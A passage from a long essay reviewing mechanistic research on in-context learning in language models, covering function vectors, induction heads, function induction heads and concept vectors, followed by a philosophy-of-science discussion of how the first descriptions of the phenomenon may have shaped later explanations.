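$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = P(\text{slow} \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a) - P(\text{slow} \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

If the replacement raises the probability of "slow" from 0.05 to 0.12, the causal indirect effect (CIE) is 0.07. The average output contains little information about any one query because it mixes 100 of them, but all 100 prompts share the same task.

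In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads. Most of the attention of these heads at the last token went to the answers in the demonstrations. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs on it:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar a^{\,t}$$

$A$ is the set of selected heads, which later researchers call function vector heads, or FV heads. To test a vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the model's running vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks. It counts only queries that the model answers correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so 100% would mean the vector fully replaces the demonstrations.

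| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Shuffled demonstrations alone raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 39.1%, which fits Min and colleagues' results with random labels. The function vector restores most of the remaining accuracy on those prompts, but much less in the two smaller models when the prompts have no demonstrations.

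The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never produced an antonym after 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', where x is the test word. With the vector added, it did so 67.7% of the time. The vector for translation into French sometimes made GPT-J translate the rest of the sentence too.

### How the vector works

Todd and colleagues argued that the vector cannot produce antonyms just by pushing the model towards certain words, in the way that adding a fixed "plural" direction to the vector for "cat" might give "cats". If adding $v$ to the vector for "big" gave "small", adding $v$ to the vector for "small" would have to give "big". Then $2v = 0$, so $v$ would do nothing.

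Todd and colleagues built a substitute for the antonym function vector that favoured the same 100 words. It produced the right antonym 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. Function vectors also had almost no effect in the last layers, where a simple push towards certain words should still work. Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out.

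*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this dependence on later components in the small model Gemma 2 2B. The task is to complete patterns such as ABA, where the last item repeats the first. With no demonstrations, the model was right 1% of the time, and adding a function vector raised this to 86%. When the experimenters disabled nine heads that read out the answer, accuracy fell to 13% because the model could no longer apply the rule that the vector specified.

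Function vectors can sometimes be combined by addition and subtraction. For a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", Todd and colleagues had vectors for copying the first country, copying the last, and giving the capital of the first. Adding the vector for the first country's capital to the one for copying the last country, then subtracting the one for copying the first, should give a vector for the last country's capital. GPT-J was right 60% of the time with this combined vector, compared with 32% after ten demonstrations of the combined task. The same method reached 6% for translating the last word into French, compared with 45% after demonstrations.

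All these tasks use knowledge the model already had. GPT-J learned in training that Paris is the capital of France, and the vector causes it to use that knowledge. Function vectors are therefore good evidence of how a model represents a task it has recognized, but weaker evidence of how it could learn a new one. Hendel and colleagues noted that they had not explained how the model forms its vector or uses it.

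### Comparing induction heads with FV heads

Olsson and colleagues had credited induction heads with most in-context learning, while Todd and colleagues had shown that a few other heads could carry a representation of a task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of heads on 45 tasks, with ten demonstrations in every prompt. It covered 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

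Yin and Steinhardt gave every head two scores. The induction score measures prefix matching on repeated random tokens, much like the one Olsson and colleagues had used. The function vector (FV) score is the causal indirect effect that Todd and colleagues had defined. Yin and Steinhardt calculated the FV score on 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on the other 19, so they selected and tested heads on different tasks.

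In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score had no heads in common. In the other five, 5 to 15% of the top heads were the same. The lack of overlap means little in the models with few heads. Four models have fewer than 150 heads, so their top 2% contains at most three, and one shared head would be an overlap of a third or more. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is 20 heads, so an overlap of 5 to 15% is one to three heads.

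The top FV heads and the top induction heads are mostly different, but the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for FV score. A researcher who ablates a few hundred heads with high induction scores will therefore also ablate many of the FV heads.

### Opposite results on two measures

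Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with their averages. Removing FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but the difference shrank as more heads were removed.

They then repeated the experiment without the overlap, sparing the top 2% of FV heads when they removed induction heads and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still hurt it badly.

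The order reversed for the token-loss difference. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had no more effect than removing random heads. In models with 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing FV heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same reversal in three newly trained models and helps explain it. Removing FV heads raised the loss on early tokens, and the damage stayed about the same through the text, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.2 nats on every token, the model is clearly worse, but the token-loss difference stays the same because both losses it compares rise equally.

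Much of the conflict with the 2022 claim therefore disappears. Olsson and colleagues were explaining a fall in loss, and induction heads still matter more than FV heads by that measure. Later studies that removed induction heads and saw few-shot accuracy drop had not separated them from FV heads. Model size explains some of the remaining conflict, since the causal evidence from 2022 came only from small models, and the two kinds of head affected few-shot accuracy about equally in the 70-million-parameter model.

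The results show that induction heads contribute more to the token-loss difference than FV heads do in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They do not establish Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads account for most of that difference in large models.

Comparing the heads by few-shot accuracy also favours FV heads, because they are selected for helping a model answer few-shot prompts, while induction heads are selected by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing does not remove this advantage. The more informative result is that ablating induction heads had little effect on accuracy when the FV heads were left intact. But this does not explain why heads that score high on both measures matter, since sparing them from one of the ablations does not show which of their two functions the model needs.

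FV heads also differ in their effect on the answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) sorts heads that respond to the demonstrated rule into writers, which support the answer, and cancellers, which suppress it. Removing a group that contains both kinds measures only their net effect.

### Induction heads that turn into FV heads

Yin and Steinhardt also looked at eight snapshots from the training of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at about step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly, while FV scores rose slowly until the end of training.

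Many heads that became strong FV heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their FV scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads formed and continued to rise throughout training. The improvement began well before FV heads appeared, so something else must have produced the early gains.

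Yin and Steinhardt offered two conjectures about this history. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads: a model learns the simpler mechanism first, which helps it learn the more effective one that replaces it. This does not explain the FV heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism, so their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more jobs. But removing FV heads with low induction scores still did serious damage, which is hard to reconcile with induction being essential to what they do.

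A direct test would remove induction heads during training and check whether FV heads still form. Yin and Steinhardt left this to future work.

### A contrary result from text classification

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, found what looks like the opposite. Given eight demonstrations of text classification tasks, such as judging film reviews, Llama 2 70B reached 80.57% accuracy. Removing the 10% of heads with the highest induction scores cut accuracy to 2.50%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 79.13%.

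The two studies define induction heads differently. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on repeated random tokens. Yang and colleagues scored them on the test prompts, where an induction head at the final colon attends to the labels that followed earlier colons. Todd and colleagues had described their FV heads as attending mainly to the demonstrated answers, so Yang and colleagues' induction heads probably include many FV heads. Yang and colleagues did not exclude these from ablation. They also used the top 10% of heads, or 512, while Yin and Steinhardt used the top 2% to define each type.

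An accuracy of 2.50% is far below what picking labels at random would score, so the damaged model had mostly stopped answering with labels. This fits their finding that a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could tell the classes apart almost as well without demonstrations as with them, even though the model's own accuracy differed enormously between the two cases. The model could already distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and the demonstrations mainly helped it express the distinction in the right words.

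Yang and colleagues then added the outputs of their induction heads to the activations of a model given no demonstrations, and its accuracy rose substantially. This is essentially the test for a function vector, so in few-shot classification "induction head" and "FV head" may often refer to the same component.

### Inducing a function

Most tasks in these studies map one familiar word to another. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) instead uses a task that contradicts what models have learned. In "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", the right answer is 7. All six models tested improved with more demonstrations, and two, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, were nearly perfect with eight.

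In Gemma 2 9B, they traced the extra step to three groups of heads, by swapping activations between prompts with ordinary sums and prompts with the altered ones. Their interpretation is as follows:

- By the time the model reaches the equals sign in "1+1=", its early layers have drafted the answer 2. The next token is 3. At that token, previous-token heads look back at the equals sign and record the discrepancy.
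- At the final equals sign, function induction heads attend to the earlier answers, pick up the recorded discrepancy, and write "add one" into the running vector.
- Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum to produce 7.

The arrangement resembles the induction circuit, except that these heads copy an operation instead of a token. With 16 demonstrations, the model got 86% of the altered sums right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from ordinary addition, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

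For an input $x$, one of the heads raises the probability of $x+1$, another raises the probabilities of all digits above $x$, and two others lower the probabilities of $x$ and $x-1$. The effect of adding one appears only when their outputs are combined.

In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the FV heads that Todd and colleagues found are all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues think function induction heads are a type of FV head that a model uses when the demonstrated rule applies to the result of an earlier step. Ranking heads on one-step tasks would miss them, so which heads matter depends partly on which tasks the experimenter includes.

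The same six heads also contributed to adding two instead of one, shifting multiple-choice answers by a letter, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places on, and addition in base 8. Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so 25+16 is 43 instead of 41, while 60+16 is 76 in both systems. The model therefore has to add two to the last digit of the base-10 answer only when there is a carry. It had learned roughly to add two, but not when to do so, and it often left out the correction when it was needed and sometimes made it when it wasn't.

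This is closer to learning a new rule than retrieving a capital city is. But the model already knew how to add one, and it learned from the prompt to apply that operation after a sum. Ye and colleagues studied only rules that shift a result by a fixed amount, and they don't claim that the mechanism covers every kind of function.

### Models with and without function vectors

The evidence for function vectors varies between models. Yin and Steinhardt found very low FV scores in Llama 2 7B and in the smallest Pythia, and adding a function vector restored performance in most of the other models but not in Pythia 2.8B. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors and task vectors carry similar information in several models, but that function vectors did not trigger tasks in Gemma 3.

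*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* applied the procedure to state-space models by treating their closest equivalents of attention heads as heads. It compared six models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Function vectors mattered in Mamba. In two hybrids that combine attention with state-space layers, the important heads were mostly in the attention layers. In Mamba 2, adding the vectors had little effect, although removing the same heads hurt performance about as much as in other models. Those heads seem to be useful for something largely unrelated to representing the task.

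One possible reason is head size. Mamba 2 divides each layer into many small heads, and the researchers suggest each may be too small to hold a task. Yin and Steinhardt had made a similar guess about Pythia 2.8B, whose heads have 80 entries, compared with 128 in other models of similar size. Neither group tested this by training models that differ only in head size.

The kind of task mattered as much as the architecture. Function vectors worked well when the model could answer from knowledge learned in training, such as a country's currency. They helped much less, and sometimes hurt performance, when the model had to interpret a passage, for example to detect hate speech. The two kinds of task mostly relied on different heads. Many of the datasets Min and colleagues used required interpreting a passage. Function vectors, as researchers usually extract them, may therefore explain few-shot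 accuracy best on tasks unlike those in the early prompt experiments.

### Changing the format of the prompt

Todd and colleagues tested their vectors on 20 other prompt templates, which changed the words and punctuation around each example. The vectors still worked, though less consistently. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) changed the format more drastically by extending the extraction procedure from demonstrations to other ways of specifying a task, and the resulting representations differed.

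Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether a model has one vector for "antonym" regardless of how the prompt presents it. They tested seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and causes with their effects, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They used two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

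Function vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same question format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even for different relations. The vectors therefore reflected the format more than the relation.

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation and different for prompts with different relations, whatever the prompts' format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The top five concept heads and the top five FV heads did not overlap in any of the four models, although both kinds lie at similar depths.

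To compare the vectors, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt with three antonym pairs and two translations into French, followed by the query "salty". Without intervention, the model gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French word for "salty" and 2% to "sweet". They then added an antonym vector from each format. The table shows the token whose probability rose most.

| Prompts used to extract the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
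|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions, French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model begin its answer in multiple-choice style. The concept vector made "sweet" more likely each time. Function vectors gave larger gains when the formats matched, but concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

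Concept vectors, however, had almost no effect on prompts without demonstrations. When Opiełka and colleagues moved activations from one format into another to see which heads restored the right answer, they again found the FV heads, not the concept heads. The models therefore represent the relation in a form that hardly depends on format, but their few-shot answers seem to depend mostly on heads other than the concept heads. Opiełka and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that concept heads may detect a task that FV heads then carry out, or that they may form a separate backup circuit.

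## Did the first description steer the explanations?

Whether induction heads or FV heads matter more depends partly on whether researchers measure the token-loss difference or few-shot accuracy. These measures come from two descriptions of in-context learning, one as falling loss and the other as learning a task from the prompt. Both descriptions date from 2020 and may also have influenced which explanations researchers looked for. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of influence in other fields, mostly biology and psychology.

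### Describing a phenomenon and explaining it

Much of this philosophy concerns mechanistic explanation, which shows how the organized parts of a system produce a phenomenon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and its boundaries depend on what is relevant to that phenomenon. A list of the attention heads responsible for in-context learning therefore means little without a description of what the heads are supposed to produce. Colaço (2020), in *Recharacterizing Scientific Phenomena*, quotes the philosophers Carl Craver and Lindley Darden as saying that a characterization of a phenomenon "prunes the space of possible mechanisms".

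A wrong description can therefore lead researchers to look for a mechanism that does not exist. *Mental Mechanisms and Psychological Construction* (Herschbach and Bechtel, 2014) gives the example of blood. Before William Harvey's work in the 17th century, physicians believed that the body had two kinds of blood, both flowing outward from the heart. Harvey showed that the valves where the veins meet the heart face the wrong way for that. He also calculated that the body would have to make far more blood than food could supply. Researchers could ask how the heart makes blood circulate only after he had corrected the description.

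Explanations also influence descriptions. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson argued that scientists often learn enough from trying to explain a phenomenon to describe it differently, which they called reconstituting it. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, examined one common way this happens, in which neuroscientists find two separate mechanisms behind what they took for one phenomenon and split it in two. The standard case is H.M., who could no longer retain new facts or events after surgeons removed his hippocampus, but could still learn new skills. Researchers took this as strong evidence that memory for facts and memory for skills are different things.

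Craver thought this inference needs limits. Each kidney has its own mechanism, and damage to one leaves the other working, but nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering. He argued that splitting a kind in two is justified only if the two also differ in their circumstances and history, such as what triggers them. For example, people acquire memories of facts by encountering the facts, and skills by practising them.

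Colaço sets a stricter standard. He argues that finding two mechanisms gives researchers a reason to suspend judgment about a description and re-examine it, but that they need direct evidence about the phenomenon's features or the conditions under which it occurs to change it. His example is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between nerve cells, which Terje Lømo found in rabbits in 1966. Later researchers found that it involved different receptors in different parts of the brain. They did not split the phenomenon into several on that evidence alone, but compared what triggers it in each place. They found, for example, that the stimulation that triggers one form can block another.

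Induction heads and FV heads present a similar problem, because each kind matters more for a different measure. By Colaço's standard, this is a reason to reconsider whether the two measures capture one phenomenon. Behavioural evidence available before anyone compared the heads already made that hard to defend. The benefit of demonstrations grows with model size while the token-loss difference stays about the same, and loss falls even in texts without demonstrations.

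Feest (2017), in *Phenomena and Objects of Research in the Cognitive and Behavioral Sciences*, questions whether scientists usually start with a clearly defined phenomenon. She calls objects of research "epistemically blurry", meaning that researchers are still working out what they are. In 1956 George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and in 2000 Nelson Cowan lowered the figure to about four. People group items into chunks, so experimenters have to decide what counts as one item before they can count. Psychologists were still trying to describe short-term memory, and they used the effects they produced in experiments as evidence for their descriptions.

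Much of the work on in-context learning fits Feest's account. Min and colleagues gave models random labels to find out what models take from demonstrations, not to test a particular mechanism. Researchers kept questioning the early description while others were explaining in-context learning, which makes it harder to say that the description steered the field.

### Signs of influence

The best evidence that the first description steered the explanations is the narrow range of behaviour that researchers tried to explain. Brown and colleagues defined in-context learning to include prompts with only an instruction, but they titled their paper "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", and lists of input-output pairs became the standard experiment. Garg and colleagues kept the pairs but replaced the words with numbers, which turned few-shot prompting into regression.

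Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, point out that most theoretical and mechanistic studies have concentrated on learning from such pairs. Language models also adapt to many other things in their prompts:

- In one experiment, introducing a sentence as the work of a "masterful French translator" improved translation more than a simple few-shot prompt did.
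- Models can continue a series of numbers that combines a steady trend with seasonal swings, although nothing in it marks where an input ends and an output begins.
- Example problems without solutions can improve a model's answers to new problems.
- After several related few-shot tasks in one prompt, a model learns the later tasks faster than the earlier ones.

Theories of regression barely address the first three of these. This is what one would expect if researchers built their theories around the demonstration format from the GPT-3 paper.

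The term "inner loop" may have had an influence too. In some methods of meta-learning, the inner loop is itself a learning algorithm, such as a few steps of gradient descent. Taking the comparison literally leads to the question of which algorithm the forward pass runs. Akyürek and colleagues' title, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, presupposes that there is one. If Brown and colleagues had called the ability "prompt conditioning", fewer people might have asked. Dai and colleagues' claim that GPT models fine-tune themselves on their prompts shows the risk of taking the comparison literally, since their algebra holds even for a layer that learns nothing.

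The token-loss difference plausibly favoured copying heads, because names and phrases recur constantly in ordinary text. This kind of influence would not surprise philosophers. In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, the first chapter of *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) list the way scientists represent a problem among the influences on the theories they arrive at. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that concepts determine which phenomena need explaining and what counts as evidence.

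### Other causes

Brown and colleagues left open what kind of learning was taking place, and their description was compatible with very different answers. Starting from the same few-shot prompts, Xie and colleagues proposed Bayesian inference and Dai and colleagues proposed gradient descent. If the description did steer researchers, it affected what they tried to explain more than the kind of explanation they gave.

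Researchers could also describe in-context learning as the fall in loss at later tokens in the context, which Kaplan and colleagues had already reported. Olsson and colleagues chose this description even though they knew the few-shot one well.

The history of induction heads is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the first description steered the explanations, because the Anthropic team found the heads before proposing them as an explanation of in-context learning. Herschbach and Bechtel note that scientists sometimes work in this order, starting with the parts and then identifying further phenomena the parts produce. Finding the heads may have made the loss measure more attractive, although Olsson and colleagues gave other reasons for choosing it.

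Limited access to models also narrowed researchers' choices. Outside researchers could prompt GPT-3 but not look inside it, so those who wanted to examine a network's weights had to use small models or wait for companies to release larger ones.

Linear regression has a known best solution, which made it attractive to theorists regardless of GPT-3. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare solvable models of neural networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists use to build intuition about systems they cannot solve. Deep learning theorists interested in prompts would probably have chosen a linear problem however Brown and colleagues had described prompting. The idea that a trained network could contain an optimizer was also older than GPT-3.

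Bechtel and Richardson warn that a historian can always choose episodes that illustrate a favoured theme. They recommend relying on influences that others have established independently, as Miriam Solomon did in her work on continental drift. Geologists who had worked in the southern hemisphere accepted drift more readily than those who knew mainly northern evidence, although both groups had the same data. Solomon explained the difference by salience, the tendency to give vivid personal experience too much weight, which psychologists had already demonstrated in the laboratory. A good case that the first description of in-context learning steered the explanations would need similar independent evidence that the wording of a problem changes which explanations scientists pursue.

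### Evidence that could separate the causes

To test whether the first description steered the explanations, a historian could classify the papers that have tried to explain in-context learning since 2020. For each paper, they could record the stated definition, the prompt format, the models whose weights the researchers could inspect, and whether the task had a known best answer. If descriptions mattered, the definition should predict the kind of explanation even among papers with the same access to model weights and the same mathematics. Otherwise, the choice of explanation would be better explained by what was convenient to study.

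The release of large open models provides a rough test of whether researchers kept to input-output pairs only because they couldn't inspect large models. By 2023, they could inspect the activations of models with tens of billions of parameters, yet Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues still extracted their vectors from lists of pairs. Work comparing these vectors with ones from instructions came in 2025. The few-shot format therefore persisted after one practical reason for it had gone, though another remained, because one-word answers are easy to score.

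Researchers working on agents also trained networks to adapt without changing their weights, but they started from the idea of an agent in an environment and studied a much wider range of tasks. Lampinen and colleagues describe systems that learn to do reinforcement learning within their memory, or that run experiments to discover the causal structure of their surroundings. This suggests that descriptions do influence research. It is weak evidence about language models, though, because these researchers were mostly building agents rather than explaining an existing model like GPT-3.

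For induction heads, dated notes and drafts from the Anthropic team could show whether the researchers chose the loss measure before or after they suspected that the heads affected it. Published papers give reasons for a choice but rarely the order in which the researchers thought of them.

The evidence so far suggests that the few-shot description had a limited influence on later explanations. It probably led researchers to study input-output pairs by default, and regression was then the natural simplification because its mathematics is tractable. The case for influence is weaker for the idea of an inner learning algorithm, which had other sources, and weakest for induction heads.

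### Counting any useful dependence on context

Some researchers have proposed new descriptions. *Reconstituting phenomena* (2015) distinguishes redescribing a phenomenon in terms of its parts from redescribing it more abstractly. Lampinen and colleagues did the second. On their account, a task gives rise to some kind of in-context learning if a predictor that sees the earlier observations can do better than one that does not:

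$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_1,\dots,o_t))\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_t,t))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $o_t$ is the observation at position $t$, and $\pi^*$ is the best possible predictor given the information in brackets. (The published formula has the inequality reversed, which contradicts the text around it.) The right side includes the position $t$ so that reciting a fixed sequence does not count as using context.

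The simplest example is a memory test in which a network sees a list of numbers and reproduces it after a delay. A trained network can do this with lists it has never seen, although the task hardly seems like learning. Understanding a pronoun also counts. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" means the trophy, and if "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. The reader has to work out which object is larger and use that to interpret the pronoun. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that few-shot learning may have grown out of such ordinary uses of context. They treat few-shot learning as the special case in which every input has the same relation to its output.

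Under this description, researchers would still test whether a model can learn something new, but they would also test whether it can learn the same thing from examples, instructions or explanations and apply it in a different form. They would look for interference between mechanisms that serve different kinds of context. The experiments with function vectors from different prompt formats are a step in this direction.

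Lampinen and colleagues kept Brown and colleagues' picture of meta-learning, in which an outer loop trains the model and an inner loop adapts to a context, but widened the range of tasks. Their formula compares the best possible predictors, so it describes the task rather than any particular network. It can identify data on which using context would improve predictions, but it does not measure how well GPT-3 uses context.

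### Why loss should fall with context

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, define in-context learning as loss that falls over the course of a sequence and argue that it needs no special explanation. A model trained to predict the next token well will do better later in a sequence because the data become easier to predict.

The loss on a whole sequence is the sum of the losses at each position. At position $\ell$, the average loss cannot go below the entropy $h_\ell$, the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for someone who knows exactly how the data arise. A perfectly trained model reaches this limit at every position. If the data are stationary, meaning that their statistics do not depend on where in the sequence one looks, the limit cannot rise:

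$$h_{\ell+1} = H(X_{\ell+1}\mid X_1,\dots,X_\ell) \le H(X_{\ell+1}\mid X_2,\dots,X_\ell) = H(X_\ell\mid X_1,\dots,X_{\ell-1}) = h_\ell$$

The inequality holds because an extra token of context cannot make prediction harder on average. The next step shifts the sequence by one place, which does not change the probabilities if the data are stationary.

Suppose a source picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the other lands tails 90% of the time. A perfect predictor has no information about which coin was picked before the first toss, so its average loss is 0.69 nats on that toss, 0.47 on the second and 0.41 on the third. The loss approaches 0.33, the uncertainty that remains once the coin is known. If the source always used the same coin, the loss would be 0.33 from the start, and there would be nothing to learn from context.

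Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on several artificial sources and compared the loss at each position with the calculated limit. The measured curves approached the calculated ones during training. In one source, a 1 never follows another 1, so the loss reaches its lowest value after a single token. In another, every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length, and the loss keeps falling exponentially. The argument applies to any architecture that learns to predict well, including recurrent networks.

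Riechers and colleagues restrict the argument to sequences from the training distribution and leave other prompts for future work. A list of demonstrations joined unnaturally may fall outside that distribution, and a prompt that uses an invented rule almost certainly does. Real data are also only roughly stationary, which would help explain why the loss of the 2020 image models was high again near the centre of the picture. The inequality does not determine how large the fall should be or explain why it appears so abruptly in training.

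Still, if falling loss is a consequence of predicting well, it is less mysterious that it occurs at all, and a study of induction heads explains how a transformer achieves it. It remains unclear why the ability extends to prompts unlike the training text, which is closer to the question Brown and colleagues raised about GPT-3's word puzzles.

### In-context learning without transformers

Another criticism is that the term "in-context learning" has become too closely tied to transformers. Explanations based on attention heads don't apply to networks without them, such as the recurrent networks of Hochreiter and colleagues. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition that covers both transformers and recurrent networks. It treats a model as a set of nested learning processes, each updating at its own speed on its own stream of data, and defines in-context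 learning as the property of having several such levels. Under this definition, transformers and modern recurrent models differ only in how the faster levels learn.

On this view, pretraining is a form of in-context learning, with the whole training set as the context. That may be useful for designing models that keep learning after release, which is what Behrouz and colleagues aim to do. But as a description of GPT-3, it drops the distinction between learning that changes a model's weights and learning that leaves them fixed, which is why in-context learning was given its own name.

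### What a narrow definition is good for

There is a strong practical reason to define in-context learning narrowly, which is that researchers can then test claims about it. Garg and colleagues' definition, for example, sets a limit on a network's average error. Zhang and colleagues' proofs about a trained linear layer and Fu and colleagues' evidence against plain gradient descent in deeper networks both depended on definitions of this kind. Nobody could derive such results from the statement that a model makes some use of context. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and the regression studies come closer to this than most work on language models.

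Nguyen adds that people who disagree about whether AI systems are intelligent often have different abilities in mind, and that separate words for each ability would make the dispute clearer. Similarly, separating few-shot accuracy from the token-loss difference clarified the dispute over induction heads and FV heads.

A narrow definition can lead researchers to explain something that matters only in the laboratory. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, make this complaint about grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later begins to answer new questions correctly. Grokking occurs mostly on small artificial datasets, and descriptions of it have shifted over time towards longer delays and sharper jumps. Jeffares and van der Schaar think such cases are worth studying mainly as tests of broader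 theories. Their complaint does not apply directly to in-context learning, which is in daily use, but it does apply to studies of a two-layer network that learns linear functions, unless those studies also help us understand larger models.

A broad description can be testable too. Riechers and colleagues studied loss over whole sequences, which is as general a measure as Olsson and colleagues', and still predicted the exact curve for each artificial source. They could test their predictions because they knew the best achievable answer, and a narrow definition is only one way to get that. Nobody knows the true entropy at each position in ordinary text, so the broad measure can't be tested this way where it would matter most.

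Narrow definitions seem worth keeping for individual experiments, as long as researchers test separately whether the results hold for other models and tasks. For example, von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that a linear attention layer learns regression by gradient descent, but this does not show that GPT models learn few-shot classification the same way.
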